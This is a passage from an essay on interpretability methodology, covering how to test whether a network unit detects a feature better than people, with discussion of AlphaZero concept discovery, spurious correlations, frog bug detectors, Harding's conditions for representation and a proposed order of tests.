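| Sex score from the retina: vessels, disc and fovea | untested | partly met | untested | untested | partly met | partly met | partly met |
| Risk score from tumour slides: tumour cells beside fat | partly met | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | met |

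The best evidence of detection and the best evidence of outperforming people come from different rows. Researchers can say what the curve and texture neurons respond to and read their weights, but nobody has tested those neurons fairly against people. The sex and race scores are easy to check against records, and they are far more accurate than people's judgments. But those records describe people, not visual features, so these rows only partly meet criterion 5. The AlexNet trained on contour paths comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence, because its researchers drew the feature themselves and then tested people on it.

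A large lead over people is poor evidence of what a unit detects. The closed-outline network and the path-trained AlexNet both beat people, but they failed under different changes. The closed-outline network failed when only line thickness changed. AlexNet failed when the elements no longer lined up, as an alignment detector should.

A feature's relevance to the label varies independently of both. The "hummingbird" direction responded to feeders in photographs from outside ImageNet, and the network then wrongly classified those photographs as showing hummingbirds. Tumour cells beside fat still predicted deaths when pathologists in Milan scored them by eye.

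Mechanism is the easiest criterion for a claim to do without. It would be unreasonable to reject a unit that met all the other criteria just because nobody had read its weights. Reading the weights matters most for images unlike any that researchers have tested the unit on.

### Whether people must be able to learn the feature

None of the seven criteria requires that people can name the feature or learn to see it. Some researchers build teaching into their definition of what a network knows. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any person. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searches it for chess knowledge that people lack, and defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task.

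Each concept is a direction $v$ in AlphaZero's activation space. When AlphaZero plans a move, it compares possible lines of play. The researchers took a line it preferred and an inferior one, and looked for a direction that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the preferred and the inferior line. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries, to keep each concept minimal. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

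They then kept a direction only if studying examples of its concept helped another AI agent to play such positions, and only if the concept contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from games between people. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games filled more dimensions of the activation space than grandmasters' games did, which suggested there was something new to find there.

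Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried more puzzles. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which takes longer and looks like giving up the initiative.

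Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary, and it had only four players. Still, it indicates that people can learn a concept without having a name for it. The researchers found it hard to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples instead of descriptions. A rule that people must be able to name a feature would therefore exclude some features they can learn.

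The study is less helpful on whether a feature has to be learnable. Its filter removed any concept that the other AI agent couldn't learn, so we don't know how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. The study also counted choosing AlphaZero's moves more often as improvement. That's sensible in chess, where AlphaZero's results against other players show that its moves are good. The same standard would be a bad one for 3b:379, because a labeller who learned to agree with the neuron might only have learned to repeat its false alarms.

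The main argument against requiring teachability is that it measures the learner's abilities. Dogs hear whistles that are too high for people to hear, even with training, but a microphone can confirm that the sound is there. Similarly, a unit might detect a difference in brightness too small for human eyes, and a program that had drawn the difference could confirm it.

The claim needs a description of the feature that doesn't depend on the unit, such as a word, a rule in a drawing program or a laboratory measurement. The invisible CIFAR-10 patterns don't yet have one, which is a more serious problem than their invisibility.

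An unanswered forum post, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, asks why anyone expects a network's features to make sense to people. It mentions a working definition from Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, in which a feature is something a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. Because this definition depends on what the network represents rather than on what people understand, it's hard to tell when a neuron has responded without its feature being present.

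### Which sense of "spurious" to use

Researchers also disagree about whether "spurious" is a statistical, causal or human-centred notion. The first two senses overlap, because the usual statistical definition is itself about causes. Bell and Wang illustrate this definition with the tides. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, but lighting up the night wouldn't move the sea. The correlation is spurious by this definition, but it is stable, and brightness could be used to predict the tidal range fairly well.

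Other definitions leave causes out. *The Clever Hans Mirage* starts from the idea that correlation doesn't imply causation, but its formal definition mentions only an attribute that is associated with a label but not predictive of it.

Bell and Wang's main example is a network that was supposed to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of each image, in a slightly different place at each hospital, and the network used the token. Bell and Wang list four possible complaints:

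- The token has nothing to do with pneumonia.
- The network may fail at other hospitals.
- No doctor would diagnose pneumonia that way.
- Patients could come to harm.

A review of 287 papers found the concern about harm in 80 of them. It concludes that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and depends mostly on what someone wants from the model.

That conclusion is right about labels, but none of the four complaints is about whether the network detected the token. A causal notion works well for that question and doesn't depend on anyone's aims. If only the token moves and the activation changes, the unit responds to the token's position. Bell and Wang point out that researchers can't intervene in training data, which are a fixed snapshot of the world. With a trained network, though, researchers can change the picture and run the network again as often as they like.

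Applying a causal notion to the label takes more care. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, which is why the shadow is a sign of the disease, but removing the shadow from the image would not cure the patient. The disease does not cause the token, though the token would still help an archivist identify where an unlabelled scan came from.

Purpose also affects which other sources a result should be tested on. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation holds in every possible collection, and that researchers rarely say which collections they mean. A claim that a result generalises should therefore name the hospitals, cameras or countries it covers.

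The human-centred sense would rule out superhuman detection by definition, but Bell and Wang's criticism of it is relevant to the choice of human baseline. They cite research in which some findings about visual perception changed substantially when psychologists repeated the studies in other societies. Researchers who claim that a unit detects something better than people do should therefore specify which people they mean.

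### The frog and the fly

The dispute over what a neuron detects is much older than image classifiers. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of the eye and used magnets to move small objects around its inner surface. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that excited it most, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered when changing the rest made little difference. This procedure is close to criteria 2 and 3.

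Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre, which respond to sustained contrast, convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. Earlier researchers had mapped the frog's retina with spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues warned that laws found this way could be true and still misleading, because a spot has a size, a curved edge and a contrast with its background as well as a brightness. The same caution applies to tests that use drawn arcs.

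The convexity fibres later became famous as "bug detectors". A frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but it will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect. When a frog snaps at a moving pellet, the fibre has responded wrongly if its activity means "fly", but correctly if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet is a bad meal. In a pond where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, both descriptions fit almost everything the fibre does.

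*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same problem for a type of neuron that responds to small moving targets. The neuron's activity could represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People may disagree about which it represents, but they are reluctant to accept that there is no definite answer.

The philosopher Fred Dretske approached such questions through information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's notion is factive, meaning that a signal can carry the information that a fly is present only if a fly is present. Information alone therefore cannot account for false signals.

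Many philosophers, including Dretske, have added the idea of a function. On such theories, what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a fibre could likewise have the function of indicating flies even when a pellet sets it off.

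The function is hard to specify. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. The frog's feeding system needs food, so the signal represents food, and the response to the pellet is an error. Karen Neander looks at the systems that produce the signal. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* summarises her view as saying that a state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. For the frog, that is something small, dark and moving, so the pellet causes no error in the fibre. The main objection to all teleological theories, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions may not be definite enough to settle what a signal represents.

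The curve neuron raises the same difficulty, with training in place of evolution. When some gravel happens to lie along an arc, 3b:379 fires. This is correct if the neuron's function is to respond to edges aligned along an arc, but a false alarm if its function is to supply later layers with the outlines of objects. We can't settle which function it has by measuring the neuron further, because the two accounts differ only in which firings count as mistakes, not in when the neuron fires.

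A comparison with people can avoid the problem by stating the feature in advance. "Is there an arc of aligned edges?" and "Is there the curved outline of an object?" can have different correct answers for the same image, and a neuron could be better than people at one and worse at the other. The researcher has to score the neuron and people on the same question, and not switch to the other question afterwards because it gives the neuron a better score.

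### Why a detector must be able to be wrong

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns ideas from this philosophical tradition into conditions that researchers can test in language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if three conditions hold:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
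- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations. The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ measures how uncertain we are about the property, and $H(Z \mid h)$ how uncertain we still are once we know the activations. The probe's expected loss can't fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so a low enough loss guarantees that the activations carry information.

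This condition is easy to meet, because anything that correlates with cows carries information about them, including a unit that responds to grass. The use condition is stricter. Harding's test changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the system's output gets worse. Harding acknowledges that leaving everything else unchanged is difficult, because the same activations can carry information about several properties.

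The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that it represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks rather than a strict definition, and others have questioned the third. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation doesn't need it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for that paper's purposes.

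Whatever role error plays in a theory of representation, a comparison between a unit and people has to allow for the unit being wrong. Suppose we choose 100 of 1,000 patches at random and define a "unit" that fires for those 100 and no others. A person looks at all 1,000 patches and reports curves in 50, five of which are among the 100 chosen. If we assume the unit is right whenever the two disagree, we will count the 95 patches where only the unit fired as curves the person missed, and the 45 where only the person saw a curve as illusions.

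The lottery then has 100 hits out of 100 and no false alarms. The person has five hits out of 100 and 45 false alarms out of 900. Both rates are 5 per cent, so the person's $d'$ is exactly 0. Under this scoring, the lottery counts as a perfect curve detector and the person counts as guessing. Any unit would get the same perfect score, including one with random weights, so the score is not evidence that a unit detects curves.

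Cammarata's team didn't go this far, since they allowed that neuron 3b:379 might sometimes misfire. But if their attribution pictures tend to show an arc whenever the neuron fires, the pictures make its misfires look like discoveries, just as the scoring rule did for the lottery.

### An order of testing

Starting with the tests that take the least effort can rule out a claim before anyone runs the harder ones. The tests are listed below roughly in order of effort, which differs from the order of the criteria.

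1. Write down the feature without mentioning the unit. This costs nothing. If nobody can do it, the most anyone may claim is that the activation predicts something in this collection.

2. Look at images from every level of activation. For an output score, also recalculate the AUC within each clinic, machine or other group that might explain the result. This usually needs only data that already exist. If testing stops here, one may say that the activation goes with the feature in this collection, and that the obvious rival causes don't account for it.

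3. Draw or edit the feature into images, along with decoys that contain its correlates, and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as colour and line thickness. The record of what went into each image gives the unit's hit and false-alarm rates. A unit that passes detects the feature in images of this kind. If it fires as often for the decoys, there's no reason to recruit people for a comparison.

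4. Repeat the measurements on named collections from elsewhere, chosen so that the suspected accident is absent or has a different relation to the label. One may then say that the response doesn't depend on the original collection. If the feature also predicts the label there, it's a reasonable basis for the label in those places.

5. Test people on the images from step 3, after explaining the feature and letting them practise with feedback. They need the same view of each image as the unit, and results from several people. If the unit does better at the same false-alarm rate, one may claim superhuman detection, for this feature, these images and people with this much training.

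6. Read the weights. Cammarata's team expected the curve neurons to take a week and spent months on them, and those neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. Someone who understands the mechanism can predict where the unit will fail and check those predictions on new images. If they hold, the claim can extend with some confidence beyond the kinds of image in the earlier tests.
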